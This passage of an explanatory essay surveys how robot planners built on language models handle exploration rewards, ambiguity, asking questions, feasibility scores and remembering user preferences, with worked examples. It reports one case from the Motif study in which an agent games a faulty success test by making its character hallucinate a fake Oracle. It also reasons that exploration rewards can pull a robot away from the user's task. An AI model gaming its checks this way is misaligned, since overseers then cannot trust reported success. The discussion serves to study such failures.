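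ELLM's reward does not have the safe form. An agent that picks up a bottle after the suggestion "pick up the bottle" might earn 0.96, and it loses nothing when it puts the bottle down again. Rewarding each goal only once per episode stops the agent from repeating this endlessly, but the rewards still don't cancel, because an agent that has achieved more suggested goals by the end has a higher total.

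Suppose a robot has time either to bring someone tea, for a task reward of 1, or to achieve two suggested goals, for exploration rewards of 0.96 and 0.95. If the rewards add up, the robot earns more from the suggested goals, 1.91 compared with 1. Multiplying the exploration reward by a weight below about 0.52 would make bringing the tea the better choice, but to set that weight an engineer would need to know in advance what the robot might do instead. A potential-based exploration reward would not change which choice is best, whatever its weight.

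Du and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using the exploration reward only during practice. A new agent then learned a task in Crafter with the old one as a guide. The practice affected what the new agent tried, but the agent earned no reward for achieving suggested goals. Exploratory actions also became rarer as training went on. Practice still influences what the agent discovers, and if the agent never tries a good way to do the task, it can't learn that way even from a correct reward.

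Combining the rewards can also be very useful. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) worked with NetHack, a difficult game in which a character explores a dungeon. They had a language model compare pairs of short descriptions of game events, then trained a reward on its preferences. An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained directly on the score. Adding the game's own reward improved the results further. So a general sense of what is worth doing can help an agent pursue a particular objective, especially when that objective is rarely rewarded.

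In one task, however, the combination led to bad behaviour. The agent was supposed to find a character called the Oracle, but it learned to make its own character hallucinate so that other creatures could look like the Oracle, and the game's test for the task accepted this as success. Klissarov and colleagues call such cases misalignment by composition, because two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour together. The agent exploited a faulty test rather than settling for a generic goal, but the case still shows that checking each reward separately is not enough.

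It is still a conjecture that a household robot would drift towards generic tasks in this way. The theorem shows that the form of ELLM's reward does not rule this out, and the tea example shows how it might happen, but neither shows how often it would.

### The case for generic defaults

A generic default is often a sensible choice. Someone who asks for a drink while working may care more about not being interrupted than about which drink they get.

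This argument works only if the default is right often enough. Suppose answering a question takes a person 5 seconds and a wrong drink delays her by 60 seconds while the robot makes another trip. In an office where 97% of people want water, always bringing water causes an average delay of 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 seconds, which is less than the 5 seconds for the question. Where only 40% want water, the average delay is 0.6 × 60 = 36 seconds. With these numbers, the default is better if it is right more than about 92% of the time.

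The average doesn't show who is made worse off. In the first office, the same 3% of people might get the wrong drink every day, while everyone else never has to think about it. That 3% would have good reason to object, even though the policy saves time overall.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes do little harm. Defaults are safest when the stakes are low, as in choosing which glass to use, and the choice is easy to reverse. The robot can put an unwanted can of water back on the shelf, but if it throws away a handwritten note because most people don't keep scraps of paper, it can't restore the note.

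A person can correct the robot only if she knows there is something to correct. She will notice if it brings water instead of tea, but she may not notice decaffeinated coffee instead of ordinary coffee. Even when she notices the water, she may think the robot misunderstood her and repeat her request, or assume that the tea has run out. The robot could say, "I couldn't reach the tea, so I brought water." She could then accept the water, fetch the tea herself or ask somebody to move it.

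This possibility also makes some tests of abstention look too strict. Yeke and colleagues expect a robot to hold back when someone asks for a favourite drink that it can't identify. A robot that brought a likely drink and said it was guessing would presumably fail, although many people might prefer that to being asked a question. If it brought the drink without comment, the person might reasonably conclude that it had mistaken that drink for their favourite.

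## Asking the person and scoring preferences separately

A robot that can't tell which drink someone wants can ask, but if it asked before every action, people would find it quicker to fetch the drink themselves. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule for deciding when to ask, called KnowNo. The robot asks if a language model rates more than one next step above a plausibility threshold, which is set using labelled examples.

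### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo repeats these steps each time the robot has to choose what to do:

1. A language model receives the objects in view, the request and a few examples, and writes four possible next steps.
2. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The model receives the list as a multiple-choice question, and KnowNo records the probability of each letter from A to E.
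4. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
5. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Scoring single letters avoids a weakness of SayCan's language score, which tends to be lower for longer labels. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot needed more help. For requests that were vague about number, such as "put some blocks in the green bowl", it asked every time, compared with 79% of the time when scoring letters.

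The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios, each with a scene, a request and a label for the option the person meant. For each one, they calculated how badly the model had misjudged the correct option:

nonconformity = 1 − probability given to the correct option

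They then sorted the 400 values from lowest to highest. For a target of 85% success, the basic method takes the value in position ⌈(400 + 1) × 0.85⌉ = 341, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If that value is 0.75, the threshold is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and at least 341 of the 400 correct options score 0.25 or higher.

This also applies to a new scenario from the same source as the other 400. Its nonconformity is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of falling in the first 341. The correct option should therefore reach the threshold at least 85% of the time.

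That figure is an average over all the sets of 400 scenarios that Ren and colleagues might have collected, and some sets would give a threshold that is too high. They therefore adjust the calculation so that the target holds for 99% of such sets.

If the robot's set includes a correct option, the plan will be correct, because the robot either carries out that option or offers it to the person, who picks it. This assumes that new scenarios resemble the calibration set, the person answers accurately, and the text describes the scene correctly. To complete the task, the robot must also be able to carry out the chosen step.

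The guarantee holds even when the language model's probabilities are inaccurate. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for, yet KnowNo still planned 87% of kitchen tasks correctly with it, against a target of 85%. But the robot would have asked questions in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM 2, the main model in the tests.

### When the missing information is a preference

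Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in an office kitchen and at a table with toy food.

| Test | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Attempts in which the robot asked | Correct plans without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 62% |
| Sorting food by a person's tastes | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 41% |

Some of the kitchen requests were clear, such as "Bring me a Coke", while others didn't specify which drawer the person meant or could lead to something unsafe. The robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time, which explains most of the gap between correct plans and completed tasks.

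The sorting test bears more directly on what a person wants. A simulated person liked half of 28 toy foods and disliked the other half. The robot had to put the liked foods on a blue plate and the disliked ones on a green plate, but its prompt included her opinion of only ten. Each trial had three foods on the table. Without asking, the robot planned 41% of trials correctly. Asking raised this to 76%, but it had to ask in 92% of trials. When a preference is missing, even a well-calibrated robot may have to ask nearly every time.

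KnowNo can also skip a question it ought to ask. In one kitchen scenario, there were two drawers, a Coke and a Sprite were on the counter, and the person said "Put the soda in the drawer". KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person meant. Ren and colleagues say the case shows that the language model is biased towards the top drawer. If the person had meant the middle drawer, KnowNo would still have chosen the top one without asking.

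The guarantee allows this because it is an average over scenarios. Suppose 95% of the people in an office mean the top drawer and 5% mean the middle one, and the model always gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.15. In 400 calibration scenarios, the nonconformity is 0.2 in 380 and 0.85 in the other 20. With a target of 85%, the probability threshold is 0.8, so the robot never asks. It is right 95% of the time, well above its target, but it is wrong every time for anyone who always means the middle drawer.

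Raising the target to 99% would move the threshold to 0.15. Both drawers would then pass, so the robot would ask everybody. It can't ask only the people likely to mean the middle drawer, because the model gives the same probabilities for everyone who says the same words.

Calibrating the system for one person would help. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting its examples in a person's home, where she could tell it what she really intends. But labelling 400 scenarios took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants help around the house. The examples would also change the threshold but not the model's ranking. If she always means the middle drawer, the robot would learn to ask her more often, but the model would still rank the top drawer first.

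Some of the kitchen requests have several acceptable answers. For "Bring me something to drink", Ren and colleagues counted Red Bull, Pepsi and tea as equally correct. KnowNo chose the tea without asking, and as with SayCan's raters, this counted as a success whichever drink the person wanted.

When a task has several steps and several acceptable answers, the guarantee depends on how the person replies. The proof requires her to pick the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, so the robot lists the options in that order and asks her to choose the first acceptable one. If she would accept either a Coke or a Pepsi but slightly prefers the Pepsi, she could end up with the Coke by following this instruction.

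### Removing questions with a feasibility score

Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*, try to reduce the number of questions. Their LAP system uses KnowNo's multiple-choice method but multiplies the model's confidence in each option by a feasibility score. They define the product as the probability that the user intends that option.

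That description is too strong because the feasibility score, like SayCan's affordance score, doesn't depend on who is asking. The product is closer to an estimate of whether an option is both wanted and feasible.

The feasibility score can come from three sources:

- **The list of objects in view.** The score is 1 if the list contains every object the option mentions, and 0 otherwise.
- **An object detector.** The score is the average probability that the objects are in the camera image.
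- **The language model.** A prompt asks whether the action is "possible and safe" in the scene, and the score is the probability of the answer "True".

Two made-up cases show what multiplying by feasibility can and can't do. Both start with the request "put the bowl in the microwave" and use a threshold of 0.25.

| Bowls on the counter | Option | Confidence | Feasibility | Product | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
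| One plastic, one metal | Plastic | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Yes |
| | Metal | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | No |
| Two ceramic | Blue | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Yes |
| | White | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | Yes |

When the robot uses confidence alone, two bowls pass in each case, so it asks. Adding feasibility removes the question about the metal bowl, which is usually welcome because microwaving metal can start a fire. But if the person's soup is in the metal bowl, she would probably prefer the robot to tell her about the problem than to make another silent substitution by heating an empty plastic bowl.

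The blue and white bowls are equally usable, so feasibility can't help the robot choose between them. Both still pass the fixed threshold, and the robot correctly asks which one the person wants. But if both bowls were slippery and had a feasibility of 0.6, their products would be 0.27 and 0.24, and only the blue bowl would pass. The robot would then pick it up without asking, although it has no more information about which bowl the person wants. Dividing each product by the sum of all the options' products would prevent this when every option is equally hard.

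Mullen and Manocha tested LAP on KnowNo's kitchen tasks with a wheeled robot that had no arm. It drove to the object it had chosen, and a person put the object in its basket. At a planning success rate of 70%, LAP asked for help 42% of the time and KnowNo 63%. In simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, LAP reduced requests for help from 30.1% to 8.9% at a success rate of 60%.

### How much comes from deleting imaginary options

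The large reduction in the simulated tasks came from the simplest score, which is based on the list of objects in view. That score is always 0 or 1, so it only removes options that mention something not on the list. The whole reduction therefore came from removing options the language model should not have suggested, not from a better estimate of which real option the person meant.

Deleting imaginary options is still useful. A question about a coffee cup that doesn't exist wastes the person's time, and an imaginary option can take probability away from a real one. But it doesn't resolve a request to put one block "next to" another, because the block could go on any side.

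For the kitchen tasks, the best version multiplied the score from the list of objects by the score from the language model's safety prompt. Each score alone also outperformed KnowNo. Removing imaginary options therefore explains part of the gain, and judging what is possible and safe probably explains much of the rest. Mullen and Manocha noticed improvements in scenarios involving safety.

The examples in the safety prompt include a metal bowl, a plastic bowl and a microwave, with the answer "False" for putting the metal bowl in the microwave. KnowNo's kitchen tasks include the same kind of request. Because the engineers had already supplied the answer, the safety result for this case is weak evidence that the model could recognise other hazards.

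Current language models may mention fewer objects that aren't there, which would leave less to delete. But in LAP's tests, the benefit didn't shrink steadily as models improved. The gap between LAP and KnowNo was wider with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo than with GPT-4.

Conformal prediction works with any score, so it could also set LAP's threshold from labelled scenarios. This would provide the same guarantee, with the same limitation for people in the minority.

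### A separate score for preference

Neither KnowNo nor LAP has a term in its formula for what a particular person likes. Huang, Xia and colleagues, in *Grounded Decoding* (2023), describe a planner that can include one. It writes each step one word or part of a word at a time, and chooses each next piece by multiplying several scores:

score = language × affordance × safety × preference

The language score depends on the request and the words written so far. The other scores measure how well the partly written step fits the robot's surroundings or a rule. Because the planner applies these scores as it writes the step, it doesn't need SayCan's fixed list of labels.

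Huang and colleagues derive the product from Bayes' rule. In simplified form:

p(step | room, request) ∝ p(step | request) × p(step | room) / p(step)

They assume that all steps are equally likely before anything is known about the request or the room, so p(step) drops out. They also assume that once the step is fixed, the wording of the request doesn't depend on the room. The second assumption seems only roughly true, since listeners took "the can" as a sign that only one can on the table was suitable.

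In a simulated task of packing food and utensils into boxes, the affordance score came from the policy that moved the robot's arm. The safety score was a rule that gave a value near 0 to any step containing the word "knife" or "red", because Huang and colleagues had declared knives and red boxes hazardous. They also used a rule for the preference score. They picked two objects at random as the preferred ones, then gave a weight of 0.5 to steps that mentioned either object and 0.1 to all other steps.

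The preference score did not come from a person. Huang and colleagues explain that there may be too little data about an individual user to train a separate model. Their experiment shows how a planner can use a known preference, but not how a robot would learn what a person prefers.

The test results also can't show how much the preference score helped, because the comparison removed all the added scores at once. For "I'd like some snacks on the right side", which used affordance and preference scores, success rose from 15% with the language model alone to 55% with the better version of the planner. For packing a picnic box, which also used the safety score, it rose from 20% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts.

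Still, a separate preference score could matter a lot in the kitchen. Suppose again that a request is vague. Tea has a language score of 0.35 and an affordance score of 0.2, while water has a language score of 0.30 and an affordance score of 0.9. If the robot knows that the person likes tea, it can add Huang and colleagues' weights.

| Drink | Language | Affordance | Product without preference | Preference | Product with preference |
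|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Water | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 |

The robot now tries to fetch the tea. If the tea's affordance score were 0.1 instead, its final product would be 0.0175 and the robot would again choose water. Because the robot multiplies the scores, it can still choose a drink that is easy to grasp over one the person strongly prefers. But if it keeps the scores separate until the last step, it can detect that the preferred drink lost only on feasibility and tell the person.

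Huang and colleagues also tested a version in a real kitchen that used a score from an object detector but no preference score. It correctly planned 58% of vague requests such as "Bring me a fruit", compared with 33% for SayCan. Both correctly planned 85% of requests that named the object. Knowing which objects were in view evidently helped the robot match "a bag of chips" to a real bag on the counter.

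### Inferring goals from a conversation

A preference score needs information about the person, which can come from an ongoing conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds on assistance games, mathematical models in which a person knows the goal and the agent has to infer it from what she says and does. Earlier versions usually gave the agent a fixed set of possible goals, but this one lets the set change during the conversation. For example, a person may ask for cake ingredients, then mention that she wants a vanilla cake for twelve, and then remember that one guest can't have dairy.

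Their method, called GOOD, keeps a list of possible sets of goals, written as ordinary sentences. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets and removes those that have become unlikely. In one version, the model then compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. The winner of a comparison gets two points for wins and the loser two points for losses. If the two are equally likely, both get one point for a win, and if they are equally unlikely, both get one for a loss. GOOD then calculates:

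mean = wins / (wins + losses)

variance = wins × losses / ((wins + losses)² × (wins + losses + 1))

The agent acts on sets with a high mean and a low variance, and can ask the person about the others. With 4 points for wins and 1 for losses, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is about 0.027. With 16 and 4, the mean is the same but the variance falls to about 0.008.

This variance measures how settled the model's own comparisons are. It would fall if the model made more comparisons, even if the person had said nothing new, so a low value alone doesn't show that the agent has learned what she wants.

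Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking step separately, using 30 questions from a multiple-choice dataset. When the candidates included several wordings of the correct answer, pairwise comparison always found it, while asking a model for the most likely candidate was right about 60% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods.

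The figures may not carry over to household requests, because the questions were not about what anyone wanted, but they suggest that coming up with the right goal can be much harder than recognising it in a list. KnowNo's "option not listed here" addresses this problem by letting the person supply what the model left out.

In the main tests, agents worked for simulated users with written profiles, either shopping for groceries, arranging objects in a simulated home or writing code. At least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed agents that relied on the whole conversation or a summary of it. GOOD made more calls to the language model, so each round cost somewhat more. Its advantage was larger for arranging objects and writing code than for buying groceries, where many different carts could fit the same profile.

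Language models scored most of these results. Human raters gave similar rankings in a small check, with a correlation of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot's actions. The raters judged the results against the user's profile, a stricter standard than in SayCan, where raters saw only the instruction. But unlike a real shopper, they couldn't tell whether the profile had left something out.

### Remembering answers and corrections

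If a robot doesn't store what it learns about a person's preferences, she has to explain them again in the next conversation. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a memory of short notes about each user. When a request is ambiguous, the agent first looks for a relevant note and asks a question if it finds none. After it acts, the user can correct it. A language model checks whether the correction contains a lasting preference and, if so, adds a note or rewrites an old one.

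In their example, a user called Kate tells the agent that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the agent brings Coke. She explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and the agent stores this. Later her taste changes, but the agent still brings tea when she wants coffee, and she has to correct it again.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, 40 in a household setting and 20 in an online shop. They gave the household users unusual preferences so that the agents could not rely on common sense alone. In the shop, the agents could choose one of three products or decline to buy any. The agents first learned about the users and then took a test without feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the agents went through another round of learning and testing.

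| Method | Household, first test | Household, after preferences changed | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after preferences changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, with questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory, with corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Memory, with both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

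In the shop, picking one of the four options at random would be right 25% of the time. The agent without a memory did barely better, so general knowledge was little help in predicting what these users wanted. This is partly by design, since many of the wrong products suited the user in every respect except one.

After users' preferences change, an agent's notes on their old tastes can make it perform worse. In the household setting, the agent that could only ask questions fell to 35.7%, below the agent with no memory. Because it had notes on the users' old tastes, it no longer treated their requests as ambiguous and stopped asking. The agent with no memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8% without learning anything, presumably because the new preferences happened to be closer to common ones, and this made the old notes look worse by comparison. In the shop, the agent that only asked questions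 improved after the change, so outdated notes don't always have this effect.

Corrections solved most of the problem, and adding questions raised the final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Questions mainly helped earlier, by reducing the agent's mistakes while it was getting to know a user.

Liang and colleagues support this division of labour with a mathematical argument. Suppose a person makes T requests, her preferences change K times, and a share γ of her requests is ambiguous. The agent may ask k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question divides the possibilities evenly among m answers. The expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than:

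K + γ × T × m⁻ᵏ

The first term is the number of changes, assuming that one correction after each is enough. The second term covers mistakes that remain after the agent asks its questions. With 1,000 requests, three changes, 20% ambiguity and two questions with four possible answers each, the expression gives 3 + 1,000 × 0.2 / 16 = 15.5. The expression leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how mistakes increase but doesn't predict how many there will be.

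Without corrections, mistakes can keep accumulating as the agent works, because it has no way to learn that a preference has changed. The simulated users always answered questions and pointed out mistakes. A real person might drink the Coke and say nothing, and the agent would keep its outdated note.

### Steering practice by one person's wishes

All these methods apply after the robot has learned its skills. If it never learned to handle a packet of tea, asking can reveal that the person wants tea but won't help the robot pick up the packet.

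None of the methods described here uses a particular person's wishes to direct an agent's exploration. GUILD and the systems that give the model a task description come closest, but they use information about a job or a workplace, not about what one person has asked for.

Adding notes about the person to the prompt that suggests goals would be simple to try. The office robot in the earlier example spent 40 of its 200 practice attempts on tea, which was too few. A robot working for one tea drinker could spend 100.

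Failed requests might make the best notes for this purpose. A note such as "She asked for tea and I couldn't grasp the packet" records both a want and a missing skill. But the memory is empty when the robot is new and has the most to learn, and a person may stop asking for things the robot can't do.

### What asking and remembering cost

The most obvious drawback of asking is that it interrupts people. Suppose, as before, that a question takes 5 seconds to answer and a mistake takes up 60 seconds of the person's time. Counting only wrong plans as mistakes, the robot in KnowNo's kitchen test would take up an average of 0.38 × 60 = 22.8 seconds per request without asking, and 0.67 × 5 + 0.13 × 60 = 11.2 seconds with questions.

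When sorting food, the robot asked at 58% of steps, which is about 1.7 questions per trial if each trial has three steps. The average trial would then lose about 23 seconds with questions and 35 without, so asking is worthwhile in both tests.

By the same measure, LAP saves only about one second per request by reducing questions from 63% to 42%, because the success rate stays at 70%. Raising the success rate to 80% would save six seconds. These figures count a question only as lost time, but some people would mind the interruption more than getting the wrong drink.

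Frequent questions may also weaken KnowNo's guarantee, which assumes that the person answers accurately. Someone who has to answer in nine trials out of ten may start picking the first option without reading the rest. Ren and colleagues say that future versions should account for human error.

A robot that remembers a person's preferences can ask fewer questions, but storing them raises privacy problems. The household requests in Liang and colleagues' tests depend on things such as whether the user is anxious, unwell or trying to eat healthily. A note that someone prefers tea when her throat hurts helps the robot, but it also records information about her health. A shared office robot that kept such notes would also need some way to recognise who was speaking.

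Liang and colleagues store each user's notes separately, so one person's tastes don't affect another person's drinks. Storing them separately doesn't determine who else may read the notes or how long the robot should keep them. The memory functions they describe let the agent add, find, list and rewrite notes, but none lets a user delete one.
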